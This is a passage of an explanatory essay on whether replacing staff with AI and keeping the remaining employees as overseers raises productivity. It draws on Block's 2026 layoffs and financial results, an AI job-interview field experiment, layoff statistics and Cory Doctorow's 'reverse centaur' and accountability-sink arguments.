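# Replacing Workers with AI and Keeping the Rest as Overseers: Does It Raise Productivity?

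## What firms are doing and how productivity is measured

Generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, spread through offices after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many firms gave it to their employees as a tool. Some have also replaced part of their staff with AI and assigned the remaining employees to direct it and check its output. Their managers expect the smaller staff to produce at least as much as before at lower cost. Whether it does is disputed, partly because the evidence is recent and partly because "productivity" can mean several things.

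### From doing the work to overseeing it

Medical notes are a simple example. After each visit, a doctor needs a written note with codes that let the hospital bill the insurer. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital network, tried sending recordings of visits to an outside office abroad, where medical professionals wrote the notes and added the codes. The doctor then read and approved each note. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, later took over the outside office's role. The software transcribes the recording, condenses it into a note and adds the codes, and the doctor still reads and approves the note.

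This is substitution, which means using AI instead of a paid worker to do a task. The same hospital network also tried a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. That is augmentation, which means using AI to help a worker who still does the task. The same software can be used for either, depending on whether anyone is still paid to do the task.

In the firms that Armstrong and Shah studied, AI took on single tasks or small groups of tasks, never an employee's whole job. A firm that wants to cut posts therefore has to reassign work. For example, if AI saves each of ten people a tenth of the week, the firm can cut a post only after managers give one person's remaining work to the other nine.

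An employee whose main work is to direct, check or approve what AI produces is an overseer. The related phrase "human in the loop" describes a process in which a person must review or approve AI output before it takes effect. Overseers can have quite different jobs:

- An approver looks at every item, as the doctor does with the notes. The human time needed grows with everything the AI produces.
- An exception handler sees only the cases that the AI cannot deal with. One technology company in the MIT study uses a language model to summarise and sort customers' questions, and older rule-following software to send a fixed reply to each type. In customer service generally, firms want AI to answer the routine questions and pass the hard ones to people. Human time then depends on how many cases are hard, and on the AI recognising them.
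- An agent director gives goals to several AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and intervenes when one goes wrong. Armstrong and Shah compare this to work in the control room of a utility or the remote operating centre of a mine.

All of these jobs carry a checking cost, the human time and money spent verifying and repairing AI output. The firm's return on that spending depends on the detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers the detection rate.

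Engineers have studied this kind of work, called supervisory control, since the early autopilots of the 1950s. Machinists went through the same change when computer-controlled mills arrived, going from cutting metal by hand to watching a machine do it. Armstrong and Shah point out that the resulting jobs vary a great deal. Operators in nuclear power and aerospace have interesting, well-paid and sometimes intense work. People who mind automated equipment in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill the jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range in offices, from tedious review of machine-written text to skilled work interpreting and troubleshooting it.

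Which workers a firm keeps also matters, because the most expensive people it dismisses may be the best at checking the AI's work. At the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, staff use AI to draft parts of applications for regulatory approval. A novice could assemble such a document with help from trusted human experts but not with AI alone, because a novice can't tell whether the draft is right. Similarly, experienced doctors should get through the AI's visit notes quickly because they know what a proper note looks like.

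The MIT study is better evidence about the content of these jobs than about the effect of layoffs. Between 2023 and 2025, the team interviewed people at more than 20 companies, mostly large and long-established, and often spoke to managers rather than the workers whose jobs had changed. The companies only began discussing agents near the end of that period. AI use did not coincide with significant layoffs at these firms, so the study mostly shows people becoming overseers while their colleagues stayed.

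### Measures that can disagree

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, including labour, AI and other capital. Unit cost is total spending divided by the number of units made. Return on investment is the net gain from a purchase divided by its price. A firm can do well on some of these measures and badly on others in the same year.

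A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each paid 1, who make 100 units. It cuts 40 workers and pays 30 for AI. The remaining 60 workers, using the AI, make 90 units.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Spending on wages and AI | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Units made | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Units per worker | 1.0 | 1.5 | +50% |
| Unit cost | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Units per unit of all inputs | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |

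Output per worker rises 50% because that measure leaves out the 30 now spent on AI. If the AI is counted as an input at a fixed price, the gain disappears, because total input and output both fall by 10%. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces workers but barely lowers the cost of production.

The example also shows how easily a firm can report a productivity gain while its unit cost rises. With 60 workers left, output per worker rises if they make more than 60 units, but unit cost falls only if they make more than 90. If they make 75, output per worker is up 25%, but each unit costs 1.2 instead of 1. If they matched the old output of 100, unit cost would fall to 0.9.

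Return on investment depends on which costs and revenues are counted. The firm spends 30 on AI and saves 40 in wages, a net gain of 10 and a return of 33%. But if each unit sells for 1.2, selling ten fewer units reduces revenue by 12, so the gain of 10 becomes a loss of 2 and the return is about −7%. Severance pay would lower the return further.

Armstrong and Shah use a stricter measure of labour productivity, value added per labour hour. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services, including any AI subscription. At a selling price of 1.2, value added per worker in the example rises from 1.2 to 1.3, or 8% rather than 50%. If the 60 remaining people each work 10% longer, output per hour rises by 36% rather than 50%.

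These figures don't reflect quality unless someone adjusts them for it. With AI, auditors can search all of a company's records for anomalies instead of a sample. Armstrong and Shah doubt that this saves time overall, but the audits may be better, and a count of audits per hour would not show the improvement. Such counts are at least as likely to overstate productivity when the remaining workers oversee AI. If the overseers let faulty work through, the table's figure of 90 units is too high. One manufacturer in the MIT study stopped looking at productivity gains from AI because too many other things, such as demand and supply chains, affected the number.

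Measured productivity can fall at first when firms adopt a new technology, because they divert resources to reorganising and to other investments the technology needs. Stanford economists Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal make this point in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that draws on work up to July 2026. A stall or dip in productivity followed by a rise is called the productivity J-curve. Because of this pattern, a poor first year does not prove the investment was bad. But any firm with poor results can also use the J-curve as an excuse, unless it says in advance when productivity should rise.

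### How common the cuts are

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 announced US layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. Using its own model, Goldman estimated the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that announced layoffs are only part of the effect.

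Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. Its monthly count of cuts attributed to AI varies widely. The count reached a record 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, then fell to 1,265 in October and rose again in November. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that the total for January to November was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts.

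Surveys disagree about how many firms have changed employment because of AI. In Census Bureau data cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms report any effect, with as many gaining jobs as losing them. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* reports that 31% of companies said they had already reduced headcount because of AI. Part of the difference is probably due to who responds, since the Census sample represents all American businesses, most of them small, while the other survey was run by a trade magazine. The share also varies by industry. In an October 2025 Goldman Sachs survey of its own bankers about their clients, the bankers said 11% of companies were linking layoffs to AI, compared with 31% in technology, media and communications (Fortune, 2025). Some 47% of the bankers said clients used AI mainly to raise productivity or revenue, and a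 fifth said mainly to cut costs.

Firms make many of these cuts before they have measured any result. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 and published the answers in *Harvard Business Review* the next month. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made small or moderate cuts in headcount and another 21% had made large ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. The executives were reporting their own motives, but they had little reason to admit to cutting early unless it was true, so their answers are fairly believable.

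The consultancy Oliver Wyman also found that 53% of chief executives thought it too early to judge the return on AI, up from 41% a year before, and that 67% of companies were still mainly planning or piloting it, according to Tom's Hardware. John Graham, who works on a survey of finance chiefs, told Fortune (2026) in March that the productivity executives see is more wished for than realised. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said of the November cuts that consumer-goods makers and insurers were tying AI to long-term plans for how they would work. Such a plan may succeed, but a firm that cuts 40 workers because of it does not yet know whether the other 60 will make 100 units, 90 or 75.

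### Why "because of AI" is weak evidence

Companies that blame AI for layoffs may not be using it to do the work of the people they laid off. The SIEPR economists think that some of these companies are shedding people they hired in the rush of the pandemic years, and that others are freeing cash to invest in AI. Andy Challenger also pointed to AI spending in April 2026, when he said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". When a company cuts jobs to fund AI, AI causes the layoff without taking over the work, which either goes to the remaining staff or stops.

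A company may also attribute layoffs to AI because "we are ahead in AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called this "AI-washing". The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce. Angelo (2026) reported that many had done so regardless of AI adoption, and that the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on investment.

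New York's layoff notices offer a rough test of whether employers attribute job cuts to automation. American employers must give notice of mass layoffs under WARN rules, and since March 2025 New York's form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers that tick it must name the technology. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had filed by February 2026 and none had ticked the box. Yet Amazon had cut 14,000 middle managers in October 2025 while, according to Fortune, preparing for advanced AI with a "leaner" workforce.

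The National Law Review gives two possible explanations, that AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or that employers were not reporting it, and the form doesn't show which is correct. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The New York filings do show that the reason employers give depends on who is asking. Better records may come from Connecticut, which began requiring similar disclosure in October 2026, and from California, where a rule takes effect in July 2027.

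The national totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. AI-attributed cuts in the first eleven months of the year rose from 54,694 in 2025 to 142,393 in 2026. Over the same period, all announced cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), partly because government cuts had been very high the year before. The rise in the AI count could reflect more substitution or a new habit of describing ordinary layoffs as AI layoffs.

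Layoff counts can also understate how much firms are replacing workers with AI. Human resources executives say that AI's effect shows more in merged roles and in hiring that never happens than in layoffs, according to the SIEPR brief. A firm can replace workers with AI for years without dismissing anyone. Layoff counts therefore roughly indicate how often firms say they are replacing workers with AI, but provide very little evidence about whether doing so raises productivity.

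### Three views

Some people, including the management of the payments company Block, expect a smaller staff directing capable AI to produce more than the larger staff did, at lower cost. Others call this a false promise, arguing that overseers cannot properly check what the AI produces and are really there to take the blame when it goes wrong. A third group thinks the gains are real but come late, after firms have reorganised, and remain limited by bottlenecks, the steps that cap total output however fast the others become.

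## The case that fewer people directing AI will produce more

Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and runs Block, made the best-known version of this case in a letter to Block's shareholders on February 26, 2026. Block owns Square, a payment service for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, a phone app for payments, savings and loans. Dorsey announced that the company would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Block was profitable and growing at the time, and he argued that a smaller staff with AI would outperform the larger one.

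### Dorsey's argument

Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* argues that a much smaller team, using the tools Block is building, "can do more and do it better". Dorsey and Amrita Ahuja, who is both finance chief and chief operating officer, have since explained the reasoning in interviews and letters.

They start from the premise that AI can now do much of the work at far lower cost. In early 2024 Block began building goose, an agent that uses other companies' language models to write code, draft emails and carry out routine procedures. Ahuja said in March 2026 that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since the previous September (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). One team had built a credit-risk model in a fraction of the three months such work used to take. Dorsey also thinks AI tools are improving so fast that a company staffed for today's tools will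 soon have too many people.

People must still decide what to build and judge the results. In Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Dorsey predicts that software will become abundant while judgment and trust become scarce. Block's coding agent, Builderbot, is an example of this division of work. By early April it was making 15% of the changes to Block's live software, with a person deciding only whether to release them, according to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). Builderbot and other AI tools also do part of the checking, and reviewed over 90% of proposed changes in the first half of April. The argument holds only if the remaining human judgment, especially the checking, takes much less time than the work itself once did.

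People on small teams also spend less time keeping each other informed. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of six contains 15, so a 40% cut removes two-thirds of the pairs. Large companies avoid much of this talk by putting managers between teams, but decisions then have to pass through those managers. Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a Block board member, argue in a note that AI is prompting a shift away from this kind of hierarchy. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their decisions, designs and code already exist as records that AI can read. In July 2026 the company launched Buzz, a system in which people and agents work together, partly to reduce "coordination drag".

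The savings are then supposed to pay for growth. Ahuja said Block would keep hiring in sales and AI engineering. Excluding restructuring costs, the company spent 9% less on product development in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 22% more on sales and marketing. If this works, Block would resemble a version of the earlier hypothetical firm in which the 60 remaining workers make more than the original 100 units.

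None of these premises requires a firm to cut 4,000 people at once. In a post quoted in American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*, Dorsey said he did so because "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale". He also wanted to act before the company was forced to, while it could afford to treat people generously. Those who left received at least 20 weeks' pay. He expected most companies to make similar changes within a year, and by August he was recommending the strategy to other businesses (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

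Block decided how many jobs to cut through a planning exercise. After trying new AI models over the December holidays, its leaders asked for the "minimal number of people" needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and meet the company's promises to investors while rebuilding it around AI. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that they left a buffer for mistakes and that Dorsey admits they made some. Ahuja describes the decision as the end of a two-year process, with no percentage target set from above. But on February 7, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) still reported a cut of up to 10%. Block had two years of experience with AI tools when it chose to cut about 40%, but it had not tried running with so few people.

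### Block's results since the cuts

Block's preferred measure of output is gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services. Its preferred measure of profit is adjusted operating income, which counts wages, marketing, software and loan losses as costs but leaves out restructuring and legal charges.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
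|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.29 billion | 9% | $466 million |
| Q2 2025 | $2.54 billion | 14% | $550 million |
| Q3 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% | $480 million |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | $588 million |
| Q1 2026 (cuts in February) | $2.91 billion | 27% | $728 million |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $864 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | $923 million |

Both measures kept rising after Block lost two-fifths of its staff. In the third quarter, adjusted operating income was 92% higher than a year earlier. Product development spending fell 11% to $636 million, according to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. The article took the drop as a sign that AI was making up for the lost staff. Block has also raised its 2026 gross profit forecast three times since February, from $12.20 billion to $12.63 billion.

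The number of changes to live software per engineer at the company also grew, reaching more than 2.5 times its January level by mid-April. Part of that increase came from dividing by fewer engineers. If engineering shrank by 40%, like the company as a whole, the total number of changes rose by about half. The number of changes is also a weak measure of their value, since AI may split the same work into more, smaller changes.

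Quality apparently did not suffer. The share of changes followed by an incident, such as an outage, was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter. The rate had therefore roughly halved before the layoffs, so better tools or more careful engineering probably explain much of the fall. Smaller changes would also lower the rate, because less can go wrong in each one. Still, Block reported further improvement in the two months after the cuts, when failures might have increased if it had dismissed too many of its experts.

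On a call with investors in August, Dorsey was asked for proof that the reorganisation was on track. He pointed to how fast Block was releasing products, and in particular to the very small team behind Buzz (StatementDog's transcript, *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Faster releases are useful only if customers want the products. Block did not expect its first revenue directly from AI tools until the fourth quarter, so the growth in the table came from its existing business in payments, banking and loans.

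### How much of the gain came from AI

Ahuja's main evidence is gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and barely changed as Block grew from a few thousand workers to around 13,000. It then reached about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its February targets.

Most of that last jump comes from the layoffs, and only the rest comes from growth. Block made $10.36 billion of gross profit in 2025. If it made the same amount with 6,000 people, gross profit per employee would be about $1.7 million, even though the total had not grown. Part of the previous year's rise also came from having fewer employees. Gross profit grew 17% in 2025 while gross profit per employee grew about 33%, which implies that the number of employees fell from just under 12,000 to just over 10,000.

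The growth came largely from lending. In the second quarter of 2026, the part of Block that includes loans supplied $387 million of the $629 million increase in gross profit. In the third quarter, Cash App's gross profit rose 27% and Square's 14%, and Block issued $19 billion of consumer loans, 40% more than a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the quarter's jump in adjusted profit almost entirely to lending. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also mentions steady consumer spending, which Block's staffing did not cause.

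Lending can expand quickly without many extra workers, but it requires capital. Block put $2.8 billion into its loan products in the year to March 2026, which gross profit per employee doesn't account for. Gross profit also excludes losses from loans that customers fail to repay, because Block records them as an operating expense. 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026) reported that losses on loans and other transactions rose 65.6% to $601.7 million in the third quarter. Subtracting these losses from gross profit in both years reduces its growth from 22% to about 15%.

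That still leaves a gain in efficiency. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and adjusted operating income by $443 million, so the costs deducted between the two rose by roughly $135 million. Loan losses rose by about $240 million, so Block's other adjusted costs, including wages, marketing and AI, must have fallen by a combined $100 million or so, or about 6%.

So Block's output, after loan losses, rose about 15% while its other costs fell about 6%. Output per dollar of those costs rose by about a fifth. This rough calculation omits the cost of the capital behind the loans, but it is a fairer test than gross profit per employee because it includes spending on AI. It also suggests that 24/7 Wall St. exaggerates a little in crediting lending with almost all of the improvement, since lower costs account for about a quarter of the rise in adjusted profit.

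Adjusted operating income leaves out large restructuring and legal charges. Block recorded $852 million of these in the first quarter and made an operating loss of $172 million under standard accounting rules. Its second-quarter operating income under the same rules was $447 million, down from $484 million a year earlier. Another $435 million of charges followed in the third quarter, mostly for legal matters. The legal charges may be unrelated to AI, but the restructuring charges, about $495 million in all, resulted from the cuts. At $100 million a quarter, the lower costs would take about five quarters to cover them. Counting all the wage savings, including those Block spent on marketing, might shorten that time.

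Block may simply have had too many employees, in which case it could have dismissed many of them without AI and lost little output. Dorsey agrees that Block "over-hired during COVID", partly because it ran Square and Cash App as separate organisations, but says the company corrected that in 2024. He argues that blaming over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a business that had also expanded into lending, banking and instalment payments. Ahuja told Estrada, "I don't think this is about bloat."

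Ahuja's figures give this reply some support. Gross profit per employee held steady as Block hired, and it should have fallen if the new employees had done nothing useful. But steady is not very impressive for a software company, which can often serve more customers without hiring in proportion.

The timing also weakens Ahuja's case. Block had been using Goose for about 18 months by March 2026, so the tool arrived around September 2024 and cannot explain much of the rise to $750,000 that year. By then Block was already restructuring and its share price was lagging, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). It cut jobs repeatedly before Dorsey gave AI as the reason. *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’* (Estrada, 2026), a second article on Ahuja's figures, notes that market conditions, new products and ordinary cost control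 also affect them. Over-hiring and AI can both be part of the explanation, and Block's accounts don't separate their effects.

Block's gross profit growth had climbed from 9% to 24% during 2025, before the cuts, and it peaked in the quarter when they happened. Nobody can observe what Block would have earned with its old staff, so the closest comparison is the company's own earlier forecasts. In August, Ahuja said growth would be in the mid-teens by the end of 2026, in line with what Block had told investors in November 2025. This evidence suggests that the cuts neither sped up nor slowed growth, and that their benefit was lower costs.

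Keeping growth on its planned path with 4,000 fewer people is still a considerable achievement, and many critics of such cuts would have predicted worse. But only two full quarters have passed, and Klarna, Ford and some other companies that cut staff for AI later hired again. Ahuja also expected the remaining employees to take on more work in the near term. Block has not said how many hours they work, so output per hour may have risen less than output per person.

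### AI interviewers and human recruiters

Block lacks this comparison, but it is available for a much narrower job, interviewing applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happens when AI conducts job interviews and people decide whom to hire. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that had received 70,884 applications for 48 openings. All were for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

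After an initial screening, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, reports that 67,056 applications were randomised, 53,660 of them directly to either the human or the AI. In every group, human recruiters made the decision after evaluating the interview together with a standardised test. The plan registered for the trial, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), specifies that the groups differ in who conducts the interview. With so many applicants assigned at random, differences in the results are very unlikely to come from the applicants themselves.

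The AI did better, although professional recruiters had forecast that it would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 18% more likely to start the job, and the number still employed after 30 days was 17% higher, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). These are relative increases among all applicants. The firm found more acceptable workers through AI interviews, and they were about as likely to stay for 30 days as other hires, since starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same proportion.

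In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI as a technology for collecting information. It has the conversation, and the recruiter uses the information it collects. This is close to the division of work Dorsey describes, in which people supply judgment. With this arrangement, recruiters also filled more jobs from the same pool of applicants, a benefit that a simple cost comparison would miss.

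The arrangement had drawbacks too. About 7% of AI interviews ran into technical problems, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from an AI interview as from a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Recruiters still save time overall if conducting an interview took longer than reviewing the notes from a human one, but they save less than the number of interviews handed to AI would suggest.

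This is much better evidence of cause and effect than Block's accounts, but it supports a smaller claim. The AI conducted many similar interviews for junior jobs, and recruiters had a separate test score to rely on. Thirty days is also too short to show whether the new employees were good at the work. The AI dates from 2025, and later models may interview better or write notes that are quicker to read.

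Jabarian and Henkel changed who conducted the interviews but did not test layoffs by comparing a full team of recruiters with a reduced one. If a firm had the AI conduct its interviews and dismissed half its recruiters, each remaining recruiter would have twice as many interviews to judge and, at the review times in the experiment, would spend four times as long reviewing them. They could review in the hours they once spent interviewing, but it is unknown whether they would still choose candidates as well.

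## The case that the overseer is there to take the blame

The recruiters in that experiment made a real decision about whom to hire. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, thinks many overseers have a worse job, taking the blame when the AI is wrong. He made this argument in a December 2025 talk at the University of Washington, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, and in a June 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. He also thinks the promised savings are false because AI can't do the work of the people firms dismiss.

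### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow borrows two terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like someone driving a car, and a reverse centaur is a person who assists one. His main example of a reverse centaur is the Amazon delivery driver. Cameras in the van watch the driver's eyes and mouth, and the system deducts points if the driver looks the wrong way. Amazon needs the driver only because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

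The same software can put people in either position. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, a post from September 2025, Doctorow describes using an AI tool to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts to find a remark he half remembered, then checking the quotation against the audio. He was a centaur because he chose the tool and had time to verify the result, whereas an employee who must approve AI output at a speed set by someone else is a reverse centaur. Doctorow thinks this difference explains why some people love working with AI and others hate it.

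### Why the sellers need dismissals

Doctorow starts with the share prices of large technology companies. Investors pay more for a company they expect to grow. By his figures, they pay $36 for each dollar of Amazon's annual earnings and $10 for each dollar of Target's. A company can use highly valued shares to buy other firms and pay key staff. But a company that already dominates its market has little room to grow, and investors can quickly lose confidence in its growth. Facebook lost about $240 billion of its value in one day in early 2022 after reporting slightly slower American growth than it had forecast. Doctorow argues that executives therefore always need to give investors a new reason to expect growth, and that AI is the current one.

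In this story, an employer dismisses a worker, keeps half the salary and pays the other half to an AI company. The book gives figures for American radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, according to a review in Washington Monthly. There are 32,000 of them, and they earn an average of $360,000 a year. If employers would pay 80% of that for AI to do the same work, AI companies would collect $9.2 billion a year. Doctorow thinks the investment bank Morgan Stanley reached its $16 trillion estimate of AI's value by repeating this calculation for every industry.

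The story explains why AI companies might exaggerate, but a seller's motives don't show whether the product works. It also does little to explain why other firms would buy it. Doctorow argues that buyers can be trying to impress investors too. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a 2026 review on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his account of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business, which relied on remote staff to steer the cars. He describes Cruise as a gamble that investors would start valuing an old carmaker like a technology company.

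### The radiology example

Doctorow, who has a treatable cancer, imagines two ways his hospital could use AI to read X-rays. In the first, radiologists get a second opinion from the AI and look again when it disagrees with them. Each reads 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, and they miss fewer tumours. He would be delighted, but the hospital would have to pay for the software and need about 2% more radiologist time per X-ray. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, similarly says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false.

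Doctorow says nobody is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology more expensive. So in his second version, a salesman tells the hospital to dismiss nine-tenths of its radiologists. The hospital would save $20 million a year in salaries, pay $10 million of that to the AI company and keep the rest. The remaining radiologists would check and sign the AI's diagnoses, and any missed tumour would be their fault.

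His figures imply a wage bill of about $22.2 million before the cuts. The table shows what happens if the hospital has fewer people read the same number of X-rays, assuming they spend their entire eight-hour day reading.

| Radiologists kept | X-rays per radiologist per day | Time for each X-ray | Hospital's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, without AI | 100 | 4.8 minutes | – |
| 55% | 182 | 2.6 minutes | none |
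| 50% | 200 | 2.4 minutes | $1.1 million |
| 25% | 400 | 1.2 minutes | $6.7 million |
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 seconds | $10 million |

The hospital saves money if checking the AI takes less than 55% of the time it used to take to read the X-ray. If careful checking takes half the time, the saving is small. Saving the $10 million would require a radiologist to check an X-ray every 29 seconds, all day. Doctorow's argument is therefore stronger against firms that make very deep staff cuts than against those that cut only as much as careful checking allows.

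Doctorow has two reasons for thinking that fast checking fails. First, people find it hard to stay alert for rare events, which he calls "automation blindness". American airport screeners are very good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but they miss guns and bombs that government testers smuggle through. Second, AI's mistakes are hard to see because they resemble correct work. For example, an AI may write code that calls a software library that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. Criminals can publish a malicious library under that name, which the program will then load. Senior programmers are the most likely to notice such mistakes, but they are also expensive, so he expects firms to dismiss them first.

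These are plausible reasons to worry, but neither shows what share of errors an overseer would catch in a particular job. Some errors are also easier to catch than he suggests. For example, a firm can block invented libraries automatically by allowing only those on an approved list.

### Where the blame goes

Doctorow calls the radiologist an "accountability sink", a term from Dan Davies, a former banking regulator. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defines the term differently, as an arrangement that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. When an airline cancels a flight, for instance, the passenger can't find anyone who made the decision. His book, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, says the arrangement prevents the system from being changed by feedback from the people affected.

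Nobody gets the blame in Davies's version and the radiologist gets all of it in Doctorow's, but in both, feedback doesn't reach the people who made the decisions. A patient's complaint about a missed tumour, for example, stops at the radiologist who signed the report and never reaches the manager who allowed 29 seconds for each X-ray.

Doctorow's idea is better called the "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

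Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and the instrument the operators used instead gave them the wrong impression. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had created the conditions for their mistakes.

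Elish says a person can end up in this position by accident. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies says managers create some accountability sinks to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions on a large scale. He thinks some are necessary, since a judge should follow written law rather than personal preference.

Doctorow goes further and says that taking the blame is the overseer's real job. That is a claim about what employers intend, and his main evidence is a sales pitch he made up. It is much easier to show that overseers get blamed for errors they had no time to find.

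### The reading list with invented books

Doctorow's best-known real case is "Heat Index", a summer guide of more than 50 pages that two American newspapers, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer, distributed in May 2025. Only five of the 15 books it recommended were real, according to Swift (2025) in *2 major newspapers unknowingly publish AI book list with imaginary book titles*. The rest were invented titles under the names of real novelists. Marco Buscaglia, the freelancer who wrote the list, had used ChatGPT and hadn't checked the results. King Features, which sold the guide to the newspapers, dropped him. He called himself "completely at fault", according to Bauder (2025) in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*.

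Doctorow thinks Buscaglia was a reverse centaur. He cites Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media who worked on similar lists as an intern. Koebler was part of a team of three, with an experienced journalist supervising them and a fact-checking department to check their work. Buscaglia wrote most of the guide alone. Doctorow concludes that nobody could have done so much without AI, and that Buscaglia's real job was to take the blame for its mistakes.

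Buscaglia's working conditions support this argument. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) reports that he wrote late at night after his day job and had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words. He said King Features accepted his first draft without substantive changes. A spokesman for the Sun-Times's owner told 404 Media, for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, that the company didn't review the guide either, because it assumed the supplier had.

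But Buscaglia was not an overseer whose employer had replaced his colleagues with AI. King Features banned AI-written material and said he hadn't disclosed using it. He also had some time, since he started in February and the deadline was in March. "I should have taken more time," he said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). Looking up 15 book titles takes a few minutes, but checking the whole guide would have taken far longer. He only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because he controlled whether to use AI and whether to check it, but had much less control over the pay.

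The Sun-Times case is better evidence that production can be cheap because nobody checks the work. After the errors came to light, the paper's owner said it would start reviewing such inserts, so some of the earlier saving had come from not reviewing them.

### What happened to radiologists

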